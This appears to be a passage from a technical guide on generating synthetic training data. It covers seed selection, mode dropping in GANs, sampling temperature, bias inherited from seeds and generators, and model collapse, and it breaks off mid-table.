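The difficulty criteria may select flawed examples, because garbled instructions and wrong answers are also hard to predict. Du and colleagues trained a model on different sets of 20,000 generated instructions and found that sets covering a wider range of meanings gave better results. This supports aiming for wide coverage, but it does not show how much each rule for choosing seeds contributed.

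Farthest-point sampling needs no tags. It represents each example as a point, with similar examples close together. It starts with one example and repeatedly adds the example whose nearest chosen example is farthest away. If five examples lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line and the sampling starts at 0, it adds 10 and then 3. A random choice of three would miss the example at 10 in 40% of cases.

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, used this method to choose 2,000 of 60,000 preference pairs as seeds for a model that then labelled further data itself. They report about 40% less variance in performance across runs than with randomly chosen seeds (about 23% less in standard deviation). Performance itself improved slightly for one of their two models, LLaMA-3-8B, and was not sensitive to the choice of seeds for the other, Mistral-7B.

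How far apart two examples are depends on how the program represents them. If it mainly captures meaning, a dictated message full of recognition errors may lie very close to a typed one about the same eviction, and the program will then be unlikely to choose both. Seeds chosen by either method are not a random sample, so the developer cannot use them for a Good-Turing estimate and should use the original pool instead.

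## Choosing and setting the generator so that rare cases survive

A rare case in the seed data can still disappear during generation. The generator may never learn to produce it, or the developer's sampling settings may keep it out of the output.

### What training rewards

A GAN's generator has no direct access to the seeds. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that it learns about them only through the discriminator's responses to what it has just produced. Suppose the tenants' advice service trains a GAN that produces only typed messages, all of them convincing. The discriminator then scores only typed messages from the generator, so the generator gets no feedback on how to make a dictated one.

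The penalty for the omission is also small. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare the penalties that different training methods impose. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which adds up, over all kinds of case,

share in the data × log(share in the data / share in the output).

If dictated messages are 5% of the data and 0% of the output, the sum is infinite. With an ideal discriminator, the original GAN objective instead amounts to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the data and the output with their average. Under this measure, the penalty for omitting all dictated messages is about 0.025, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

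Most developers use a modified objective, because the original gives the generator almost no signal once the discriminator is good. Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020), in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks*, argue that the modification encourages mode dropping. If the generator makes too few dictated messages and too many typed ones, the discriminator might give one of its dictated messages a 0.9 probability of being real and one of its typed messages 0.2. In the next update, the original objective would weight the two messages by 0.9 and 0.2, while the modified objective would weight them by 0.1 and 0.8. The modified objective therefore gives less influence to the kind of message that the generator should make more often. On two standard image collections, a variant designed to avoid this problem covered more kinds of image.

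Language models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which makes the training examples as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a model for leaving out a kind of case. But Arjovsky and Bottou point out that it penalises unrealistic output very little. With only ten dictated messages to learn from, a model can meet the objective by memorising them, and then it produces near-copies. It can also spread probability over all similar text, including garbled text that no phone would produce.

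Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured whether small datasets make language models too uniform or too varied. They divided the probability that two of a model's answers to a question match by the same probability for people. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform. They fine-tuned four small language models on the answers to three opinion surveys. Three started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth started near 1, but a little fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.2 on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey. On programming problems, two of the models started more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less varied.

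Sampling error alone makes a model's answers too uniform. If people split evenly between two answers, two random people agree half the time. If a model copied the share of each answer in a sample of four people, two of its answers would match 62.5% of the time on average, because any uneven split in the sample makes a match more likely.

A model can have a good ratio even if it never gives rare answers. Suppose 50% of people choose one answer, 49% another and 1% a third. A model that split evenly between the first two answers and never gave the third would have a ratio of 1.02.

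Chat models also go through preference training, which can narrow their output further. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this narrowing to human raters' preference for familiar text. Across 6,874 pairs of answers marked as equally correct, raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more probable under a base model (one trained only to continue text). The paper shows that training on such ratings raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common.

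Their own experiment suggests that this is only part of the cause. One base model scored 45% on a measure of how much poems differed in meaning. Its score fell to 21% after training on demonstrations and to 11% after preference training, so the larger drop came before preference training. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that traced the loss to preference training. For 40% to 79% of the questions in one benchmark, the trained models' sampled answers all had the same meaning. The stage that causes the loss probably varies between model families, as work cited by Skobelev and colleagues also found.

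### Temperature, truncation and guidance

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a list of probabilities. The developer can reshape that list with a setting called temperature, T:

new probability ∝ p^(1/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. Suppose a model would write a dictated message 10% of the time and a typed one 90% of the time. At T = 0.7, these become 0.1^(1/0.7) = 0.037 and 0.9^(1/0.7) = 0.860, and after rescaling the dictated share is 0.037/0.897, or about 4%.

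| Temperature | A 10% case becomes | A 1% case becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 16% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 4% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

This is only an illustration, because temperature acts on each token, not on whole kinds of message. The loss can be much larger. If a dictated message needs three recognition errors, and each has a 10% chance at its place in the text, the model writes one such message in 1,000 at T = 1 and one in 14,000 at T = 0.7. A rare kind of message can also gain, because a lower temperature favours common wordings, which often, but not always, belong to common kinds of case. If relatives always open with "My mother", which has a probability of 10%, while tenants use ten different openings with 9% each, lowering the temperature to 0.7 raises the relatives' share to 10.4%.

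Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, if one token has a probability of 92%, no other token can be chosen at that point.

Image generators have a similar setting called guidance. At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

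prediction = without prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt).

A guidance value w above 1 exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The images match the prompt more closely but become more alike. A prompt for "a Bengal cat" tends to give a textbook Bengal in full view, and seldom a cat half hidden under a sofa. *GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that augmentation projects typically set w to 2, but it uses 7.5 for image quality and gets its variety from the captions instead.

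Raising the temperature above 1 looks like an easy way to recover rare cases, and in the table it works. In practice much of the extra probability goes to nonsense. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied the token probabilities of 14 language models. They found that a few valid tokens held most of the probability, while the other valid tokens lay far down the list, mixed with invalid ones. A higher temperature raises both. (GPT-5.5, asked for a random city, repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile".)

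The losses compound over a long text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified model, in which the valid tokens rank as the most probable and probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next in the ranking. If the output must be almost always valid, the share of valid texts that the model effectively covers falls by at least half each time it has a real choice of token. After ten such choices, less than a thousandth is left. The assumptions are artificial, but in experiments where models wrote random digits, longer sequences also gave a worse trade-off between validity and variety.

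Raising the temperature is probably a less effective way to add variety when a model generates data from seeds. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) notes that output often stays limited even at high randomness when the task is to write text similar to existing examples.

### An experiment with pet breeds

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, compared generators on classes with very few images. They took a standard collection of 7,349 photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds and set aside a fifth for testing. In the training data they cut three cat breeds to 20 images and five to 50, leaving the other 29 breeds with about 155 each. They then added 500 images to each of the eight minority breeds, from one of four sources:

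- classical transforms of the real images, such as flips, rotations, colour changes and blur;
- FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, which they trained separately on each breed's 20 or 50 images;
- Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pretrained diffusion model, which they fine-tuned on the same images;
- an equal mixture of FastGAN and Stable Diffusion images.

They trained a classifier three times on each version of the data and tested it on held-out real photographs. The gap in the table is the average accuracy on the 29 majority breeds minus the average on the eight minority breeds. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score means a closer match.

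| Images added | Accuracy on minority breeds | Gap, in points | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 12.8 | – |
| Classical transforms | 79.1% | 14.8 | 94.0 |
| FastGAN | 77.8% | 15.4 | 234.0 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 11.1 | 95.9 |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 12.9 | – |

FastGAN did the most harm to the breeds with 20 images. In one run, accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30%, a drop of about seven correct classifications out of roughly 40 test photographs.

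Gupta and Brown attribute the harm to mode dropping. They plotted the classifier's internal representation of each image in two dimensions. For the 20-image breeds, the FastGAN images formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs, while the Stable Diffusion images broadly overlapped them. The average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one was 14.7 for FastGAN and 8.9 for Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown call this a coverage distance, but it does not measure coverage, since a generator that copied one real photograph 500 times would score zero. Detecting missing cases requires measuring from each real image to the nearest generated one. The tight clusters do suggest mode dropping, but the distance shows only that FastGAN's images were unrealistic, which could have caused the harm without any mode dropping.

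The harm from FastGAN is statistically significant (p = 0.013 for the gap), but the improvement with Stable Diffusion is not (p = 0.354), and Gupta and Brown call it a promising trend. The very large effect size they cite as further support for the FastGAN result (Cohen's d = 5.03) adds no evidence beyond the p-value, because in a paired test on three runs, d is just the test statistic divided by √3. They also describe repeating only the classifier runs, not the choice of seed images or the training of the generators, so another 20 photographs of Birmans might have given a different result.

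The classical transforms widened the gap too, although no generator was involved. Every training setup, including the one with no added images, already used random crops, flips and colour changes, so the 500 transformed images mostly repeated the same 20 or 50 photographs. They also made each minority breed more than three times as large as a majority breed, reversing the imbalance. Gupta and Brown did not test smaller amounts, and some of the harm may come from the number of added images rather than how they were made.

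FID would have been a poor guide for choosing between these methods. Classical transforms and Stable Diffusion had nearly equal scores, 94.0 and 95.9, but moved the gap in opposite directions. An edited copy of a real photograph looks real, but it adds little that is not already in the training data.

The study in effect compares external with bootstrapped augmentation, so it does not show whether diffusion models are better than GANs for this purpose. Stable Diffusion had learned from a huge number of captioned web images before it received the 20 Birmans, and its prompts named the breed. FastGAN had only the 20 images, although its designers had aimed for about 100 or more. Gupta and Brown suggest that GANs become harmful somewhere between 20 and 50 images per class, but they tested only those two sizes, on different breeds, and describe the boundary as a hypothesis.

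### Settings that help

The safest choice for a very small seed set is a pretrained generator whose training data plausibly covered the rare case. Getting the generator to produce that case is still a problem, and the prompt usually matters more for this than the temperature.

A developer can vary the attributes specified in the prompt. The advice service, for example, can specify the writer, the housing problem, the language background and whether the message was dictated, and change the combination each time, instead of asking 1,000 times for "an urgent message from a tenant". In a test by *Privasis* (2026), a project that generated a large set of fictional private records, removing the record type and format from the prompts sharply reduced the variety in meaning, even though another part of the system still selected for variety.

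The prompts can cover only the attributes on the list, so the list should come from the audit. Attributes may also overlap. *CircuitSynth* (2026) describes an earlier method, TreeSynth, that divides the possible cases into the branches of a tree and samples from every branch. This works for mutually exclusive categories but has trouble with cases that belong in several, such as a message dictated by a relative. *Attributes as Textual Genes* (2025) instead takes attributes from a few real examples, then recombines and alters them. This can produce combinations that no single seed had, but it relies more on the language model to keep them realistic.

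Rewriting real examples one at a time is another way to avoid the generator's most common outputs. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used this to remove offensive content from a collection of online posts. The rewritten posts were slightly more varied than the originals and far more varied than conversations a model wrote from scratch. But rewriting can preserve only the range of cases already in the seed data.

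Asking for several examples at a time helps when the developer needs many from one prompt. Zhang and colleagues had two language models write 1,000 maths problems each and fine-tuned three small models on the results. The table shows the average accuracy over three benchmarks.

| How the problems were requested | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.8% |
| One per request | 30.6% |
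| Five per request | 34.3% |
| Five per request, with probabilities | 36.1% |
| The same, continued over several turns | 37.5% |

Repeating a single request produced data that was worse than none. Zhang and colleagues credit the improvement to asking for probabilities, which they say makes the model reproduce the range of answers it learned before its later training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them when asked for up to 100 answers in the ordinary way, and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For a smaller Llama model, coverage rose from 92% to 94%. The evidence is therefore stronger for asking for several examples at once than for asking for their probabilities. Even when asking for probabilities works, it recovers the mix in the model's original training text, which may differ greatly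 from the mix of messages the advice service receives.

Temperature is still worth a quick test. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated training data for a detector of toxic requests at five temperatures. With a Llama model as the generator, the detector did best at a moderate temperature, scoring 46.7 at T = 0.4, 49.1 at 0.8 and 46.4 at 1.2. With GPT-4o mini, temperature made almost no difference, with all five scores between 44.6 and 45.0.

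The same researchers got a much larger gain by generating examples for specific gaps. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable pattern such as requests for help with theft. They counted a feature as a gap if it appeared in a large reference collection but not in the seeds. For each gap, they gave the generator one example that expressed the feature strongly and one that expressed it weakly, and kept only the new examples that expressed it strongly. The detector's score rose from a baseline of 39.0 to 62.6, compared with 58.8 for the best of seven other methods. Covering more of the missing features helped more than generating extra examples for each one. The method cannot fill in cases that are missing from both the seeds and the reference collection.

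*GenDataAgent* picks the real images whose correct class gets the lowest probability from the classifier, has a language model write slightly different captions for them, and generates images from those captions. The paper tests this method on several collections, including the full version of the pet photographs and a set of 200 bird species. The ratio in the table is the accuracy on the worst class divided by the accuracy on the best, so a higher ratio means a fairer classifier.

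| Training data | Pets: accuracy, ratio | Birds: accuracy, ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 93.6%, 0.40 | 83.1%, 0.13 |
| With untargeted generated images | 94.2%, 0.48 | 83.1%, 0.00 |
| With *GenDataAgent* | 94.7%, 0.56 | 83.9%, 0.25 |

On the birds, untargeted generation left average accuracy unchanged, but the model stopped recognizing at least one species that it had occasionally recognized before. Adding ten times as many untargeted images as real ones gave lower accuracy than adding an equal number. The ratio is a noisy measure because it depends on a single worst class. Targeting hard images requires at least one real image of the case, which limits its use for coverage gaps.

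A developer who knows the target shares can set a quota for each kind of case, and should apply it to the examples that survive filtering. The advice service wants 10% of its messages to be dictated, but its filter, as before, passes only 30% of those and 92% of the rest. If the developer requests 100 dictated messages in every 1,000, only about 3.5% of the survivors will be dictated. To reach 10%, the developer has to request about 254 in every 1,000, of which 76 will survive, along with 686 other messages. Repairing the filter would be better, because the dictated messages that pass are likely to be those with the fewest recognition errors.

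## Keeping track of bias from the seeds and from the generator

A pretrained generator can supply cases that the seeds lack, but it also adds its own bias. In a large augmented set, that bias can easily outweigh whatever is in the seeds.

Suppose a job centre wants to train a model on interviews with jobseekers. It has 100 real transcripts, and 30% of them are with people over 55, which matches its clientele. A language model writes another 9,900 transcripts, and 10% of those are with people over 55. In the combined set of 10,000, the share is

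0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.2%.

Better seeds would hardly change the total. Even if all 100 real transcripts were with people over 55, their share would be only 10.9%, as long as the generator's output stayed the same.

Skews of this kind are common. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when language models were given only answers to a personality test and invented people to match, the resulting populations leaned heavily towards young, educated, white, Western and heterosexual people with progressive views.

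### Separating the two biases

The generator's output usually depends on the seeds as well, because some of them are in the prompt. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, treat the output as a mixture. In simplified form,

generated share ≈ (1 − α) × generator's own share + α × seed share.

The generator's own share is the share it produces from the same prompt with no examples. The weight α runs from 0, where the examples have no influence, to 1, where the output follows them completely. If the job centre's generator has an own share of 5% and α is 0.2, the generated share is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

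A developer can estimate the influence of the seeds by changing their composition and measuring the output. Suppose that raising the share of people over 55 in a prompt's examples from 10% to 30% to 50% raises their share of the output from 6% to 10% to 14%. Each extra 10 percentage points in the seeds then adds 2 points to the output, a slope of 0.2. If the relationship stays linear, a prompt with only over-55s would give 24%, so a developer who wants 30% can't reach that by choosing different examples and has to ask for the age explicitly.

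Adding examples to a prompt can also change the output just because the prompt becomes longer or more structured. To control for this, Recasens and colleagues compare against a prompt filled with examples that the model wrote without being shown any.

A generator that follows its examples closely is instead vulnerable to bias in them. Recasens and colleagues tested four open models that generated tables of personal records, and found that even a mild skew in the examples distorted the output. Someone who supplied a small part of the examples could make a classifier trained on the output unfair to a chosen group while its overall performance stayed high. Adding warnings to the prompt and preprocessing the examples reduced the harm, but they found no single defence that controlled every fairness measure without lowering performance.

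### Drift towards the generator's own level

If a developer uses each round's output as the next round's examples, the mixture formula predicts that the job centre's share would go from 30% to 10%, then 6%, then 5.2%. If it had started at 1%, it would have risen to 4.2% and then 4.8%. Either way, it approaches the generator's own 5%.

Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, observed something similar. They started with sets of 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities. Each set had low, medium or high gender bias. A small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, wrote five new instructions from each instruction, then five from each of those, for three rounds in total.

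They measured bias in two ways. The embedding measure is the share of instructions whose numerical representations are much closer to those of typical male-associated instructions than to those of female-associated ones, or the reverse. The pronoun measure is the share of gendered instructions that pair a pronoun with a stereotypical job.

| Bias in the seeds | Embedding measure, seeds to round 3 | Pronoun measure, seeds to round 3 |
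|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 to 0.109 (+36%) | 0.200 to 0.342 (+71%) |
| Medium | 0.180 to 0.134 (−26%) | 0.467 to 0.579 (+24%) |
| High | 0.273 to 0.203 (−26%) | 0.542 to 0.535 (−1%) |

Kattamuri and colleagues conclude from the embedding measure that the model has its own level of bias, between 0.11 and 0.13. The gap between the highest and lowest runs halved, from 0.193 to 0.094, but the high-bias run still ended far above that range. The 36% rise also depends on very few biased seeds. Its starting score of 0.080 on 50 seeds means four biased instructions, and a fifth would have cut the rise to 9%. The pronoun measure shows little sign of falling from any starting point. Drift toward the model's own level is plausible, but results from one small model are weak evidence for it.

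No one trained the generator between these rounds, so its own level of bias stayed fixed. That level can change if developers retrain the generator on its output, as in the growing gap between men and women that Proskurina and colleagues measured, or if they train it to maximise a reward.

Kattamuri and colleagues also tried adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered instruction, so that the set included male nurses and female engineers. To measure the downstream effect, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether an instruction was male- or female-associated, and used the difference between the two predicted probabilities as the measure of its bias. Swapping cut the average bias from 0.207 to 0.018, a 91% reduction. Adding the same number of neutral instructions instead gave 0.219, so the reduction was not due to having more data.

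The embedding scores were higher with swapping than without, but not significantly (p = 0.80). Swapped instructions are more clearly gendered, which raises the embedding score even when the two genders are balanced. A developer relying on that score alone would have rejected the method.

The 91% reduction comes from averaging the scores before comparing them, and the low-bias run dominates that average. The separate reductions were 98.8%, 93.6% and 31.6% for low, medium and high initial bias, which average 75%. A classifier trained on equal numbers of male- and female-associated instructions also tends to give both kinds similar probabilities, so the score may partly reflect the balance created by swapping.

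Deleting the most stereotyped instructions was less reliable. It reduced downstream bias in the low-bias run, raised it from 0.140 to 0.278 in the medium-bias run, and made no difference in the high-bias run.

### Bias inheritance

Li and colleagues ran the widest set of tests in their study of bias inheritance, which included the results on men's and women's professions. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, to write deliberately biased examples, then fine-tuned the same model on data with a generated share of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

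They distinguished six types of bias. A prompt could describe one person (contextual bias) or compare two people and ask for a biography of the outstanding one (contrastive bias). Either kind of prompt could state a single attribute, such as gender, state several, or hint at them through a name. A seventh, neutral prompt asked only for a biography of, say, a dentist.

In the gender experiments, with 3,600 biographies, the contrastive prompts caused the largest drop in accuracy on women's professions. Li and colleagues also asked the fine-tuned models to recommend salaries. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men, and the difference between the sexes was statistically significant (p = 0.0047). When the models chose whom to hire from eight names, the added biographies shifted their choices towards Spanish names and away from Arabic ones, even though the experiment was about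 gender.

A second set of experiments covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture. When generated data made up 10% or 20% of the total, detection of spam, hate speech and offensive language generally improved. But detection of content aimed at particular groups, such as misogyny and homophobia, got worse even when the generated share was small. A developer who tested only on spam would have concluded that the biased data helped.

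The neutral prompt is probably closest to what developers use, and it produced the largest disparities in hiring. When Li and colleagues repeated the process for several rounds with neutral biographies making up half the data, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Yet Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. Counting how often each group appears would therefore not have revealed the problem, which may come from how the biographies portray people or from associations the model already had.

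The direction of the bias depends on the model. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, shifted in favour of men, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on 89,600 biographies, half of them generated, shifted in favour of women, as did a distilled DeepSeek model. Li and colleagues suggest that training for fairness had left GPT-4o mini with a tendency to favour women, and that the generated data reinforced it. If so, a developer who changes generators may need a different correction.

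They tried three remedies:

- **A warning:** put a sentence before each generated example saying that it may contain bias.
- **Masking:** replace words such as "Arabic" with a blank placeholder, and "he" or "she" with "they".
- **An alignment penalty:** add the squared distance between the average representation of the real examples and that of the generated ones to the training loss.

All three remedies recovered some of the lost accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best there, the penalty worked best for salaries and hiring, and masking was generally the weakest, because a biography can be biased without naming anybody's gender. None worked in every setting. The evidence for the remedies, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, was far weaker than the evidence for most of the harms. The penalty also compares only averages, so a generated set that matches the real one on average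 could go unpenalized even if it has lost the rare cases at either end.

### When the generator copies a coincidence

Some biases involve correlations between attributes. In Waterbirds, a standard test collection of 4,795 images, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a classifier trained on it tends to rely on the background. Stable Diffusion has learned the same correlation, which makes it harder to correct the imbalance by generating water birds on land. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* that the model often draws water even when the prompt specifies land.

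Suppose a developer has 950 photographs of water birds on water and 50 on land, and requests 900 more on land. If 60% of the new images contain water, the developer's records will show an even split, but only 22% of all the images will actually be on land.

*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) points out that a classifier can learn to tell generated images from real ones and use the difference as a cue. This problem would arise even if the generator followed every request perfectly. The table shows how, with invented numbers.

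| | Real | Generated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on water | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Water birds on land | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Land birds on land | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Land birds on water | 50 | 900 | 950 |

The totals are balanced, but every generated image shows either a land bird against water or a water bird against land. A classifier could therefore label real images by their background and generated images by the reverse rule. It would be right on 3,700 of 3,800 images, or 97%, without using any feature of the bird. On new photographs, which are all real, it would still label by background, as before.

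Generating equal numbers of all four combinations weakens this cue, but the background still predicts the bird in the real images. Qraitem and colleagues prove that no mixture of biased real data and generated data can avoid the problem entirely if the two come from different distributions. The theorem shows that the cue exists, but how much a classifier relies on it depends on how easily the classifier can detect generated images. In their tests, some classifiers focused on errors in the generated images, such as a dog with three toes instead of four.

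The same could happen with text. If the tenants' advice service used a language model to generate only urgent messages, its classifier might learn to treat the model's phrasing as a sign of urgency.

### Training in stages and fine-tuning by group

Qraitem and colleagues' solution is to train the classifier first on a balanced generated set and then fine-tune it on the real data. Each stage uses only one kind of image, so the difference between real and generated images can't help the classifier predict the class. They tested this on photographs of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class had the same kind of background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of class and background the classifier handles worst.

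| Training data | Worst-group accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Generated only | 51.2% |
| Real plus a balanced generated set | 48.9% |
| Real, topped up until all groups were equal | 59.5% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% |

Mixing the sources was still much better than using no generated images. The balance of the generated set also matters. On a collection of celebrity faces, first training on a balanced generated set gave 82.3%, compared with 69.6% for a generated set with the same bias as the real images and 58.9% without generated images.

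The second stage of staged training uses biased data, so the classifier may relearn the bias. Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tune only its last layer on the real photographs, which leaves the features learned from the balanced images unchanged. To make the generated images more accurate, they also fine-tune a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on the real images from each group, such as water birds on land. With one copy per group, the generated faces of girls covered only a narrow range of ages and ethnicities. In their most elaborate version, they split each group into clusters of similar images and fine-tune a copy on each cluster.

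The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on a set of face images, where the task is to recognise gender and the accidental link is with age. In the severe versions, 99.9% of the training images follow the accidental link. Group-DRO is a training method that generates no images and concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| | Birds | Birds, severe | Faces | Faces, severe |
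|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 63.7% | 29.0% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group-DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion, not fine-tuned | 74.6% | 69.9% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned by cluster | 88.1% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

Group-DRO did better than either generator on the original collections, where even the smallest group had dozens of real images. In the severe versions, the smallest group had almost no real images for Group-DRO to upweight, and the generators' outside knowledge became valuable.

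The severe versions also had too few minority images for fine-tuning, so Basu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on the majority group and changed the description in the prompt, for example to get blond men from a generator fine-tuned on blond women. This worked for the birds, but for the faces in the table, many of the images were irrelevant or unlike the real ones, and the generator without fine-tuning did better.

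### Counterfactual X-rays

A counterfactual image shows what a real image would look like if one fact about it were different. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, used such images to break a spurious link between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They created the link by selecting which real X-rays to include. At a bias level of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women were ill. They then generated one image for each real one, with the proportions reversed, and trained a classifier on both sets.

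Changing the disease in an X-ray raises the question of what else should change. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three answers:

- **Fixed:** change the disease and leave age and lung volume as they were.
- **Associated:** also change whatever tends to go with the disease in the data. Patients with an effusion are older on average, so removing the fluid also makes the patient younger.
- **Causal:** change only what the disease affects. A diagram drawn from medical knowledge specifies that age influences effusion and that both influence lung volume. Removing the fluid then expands the lungs but leaves the patient's age alone.

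The X-rays used to test the classifiers came from a different dataset. The age gap is the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the age groups.

| Counterfactual images added | AUC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.087 |
| Fixed | 0.891 | 0.062 |
| Associated | 0.894 | 0.077 |
| Causal | 0.897 | 0.067 |

All three methods helped, and the simplest achieved most of the gain in AUC. The choice of method mattered more for the age gap, which was not a target for correction. The associated method reduced this gap least because the healthy patients in its data were mostly young and the ill patients mostly old, which strengthened the existing link between age and disease.

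The success depended on knowing which link was accidental and having records of sex and disease with which to reverse it. Ibrahim and colleagues knew which link was accidental because they had created it. The causal method also needed a correct diagram. When they deliberately reversed the arrows in a test with coloured digits, it did no better than the worse of the other two methods. The X-ray comparison has no baseline that gives extra weight to the real healthy women and ill men, so it does not show that generation was necessary.

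It also did little to help in the most extreme case, where every man in the training data was healthy and every woman was ill. A classifier trained on the real X-rays had an AUC of 0.503, about the same as guessing. Adding newly generated patients raised it to 0.518 at best, since the generator's training data had no ill men or healthy women either.

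## Limiting the damage when generation is repeated

A developer who fits a generator to 200 seeds, samples 20,000 messages and trains a classifier on them has completed one round. Rare cases may already have disappeared, but this is not yet model collapse, which takes several rounds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) also distinguishes collapse from traits a model can pick up when it learns once from another model's output.

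Developers may repeat generation on purpose, using each version of a model to write training data for the next, as in repeated instruction tuning, or to label new preference pairs. They may also repeat it by accident. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, point out that generated content has spread across the web, into benchmark datasets and even into annotations bought from crowd workers. A developer who pays for 200 human-written seeds may therefore receive some that a model wrote, which would make even the first round of generation a repeat.

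A developer who only wants more data can keep sampling from the first generator instead of training new ones on its output. Ten batches from that generator still count as one round, because every batch comes from a model fitted to the real seeds.

### How refitting loses variety

The simplest loop fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to n numbers, draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. If the numbers come from a curve with variance σ², their average squared distance from the curve's true centre is σ² in expectation. The sample mean misses that centre by an expected squared distance of σ²/n, and measuring from the sample mean lowers the result by exactly this amount:

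expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = (1 − 1/n) × σ².

With n = 20, each round keeps 95% of the variance, and ten rounds keep 0.95^10, or about 60%. The extremes disappear fastest. Ignoring any movement of the centre, the share of numbers more than two original standard deviations from it falls from 4.6% to 1.0% after ten rounds. The centre also moves randomly each round, and after ten rounds it is typically about 0.6 original standard deviations from where it started.

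Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks in most runs. A few runs end with very wide curves that pull up the average, while the median variance falls to about 60% of the original after ten rounds.

Larger batches reduce the damage from repeated generation. With 200 numbers per round, ten rounds keep 95% of the expected variance, and with 20,000 they keep 99.95%. Examples are easy to generate, so a developer with 20 seeds has no reason to generate only 20. If the loop never stops, the batches have to keep growing. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) includes an example in which each fit has a systematic error of 1/√n and the batch size must grow faster than the square of the round number. A loop that started with 1,000 examples and grew in proportion to the round number to the power 2.5 would need about 316,000 in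 round ten. Larger batches do not correct errors in the original 20 seeds.

The same thing happens to kinds of case. Suppose the tenants' advice service has a generator that learns only what share of 200 messages belongs to each kind, then draws 200 new messages at random in those proportions to train the next generator. A kind with a 1% share is as likely to be missing from the next batch as from 200 random seeds (13%), but once it is missing from a batch, it can't come back. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) shows that such a loop ends with a single kind of message, and that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its starting share. The 1% kind has a 99% chance of disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming the only kind. Its expected share stays at 1%, so an average over many projects would show no change even if every project had been left with only one kind.

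Jangjoo and colleagues study exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models. They find that, for large batches, variety falls faster in models with more parameters. They caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from those their theory assumes.

Larger batches can't prevent losses from the sampling settings or the filters, because these distort the shares in the same direction every time. The table assumes a generator that learns each batch perfectly.

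| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
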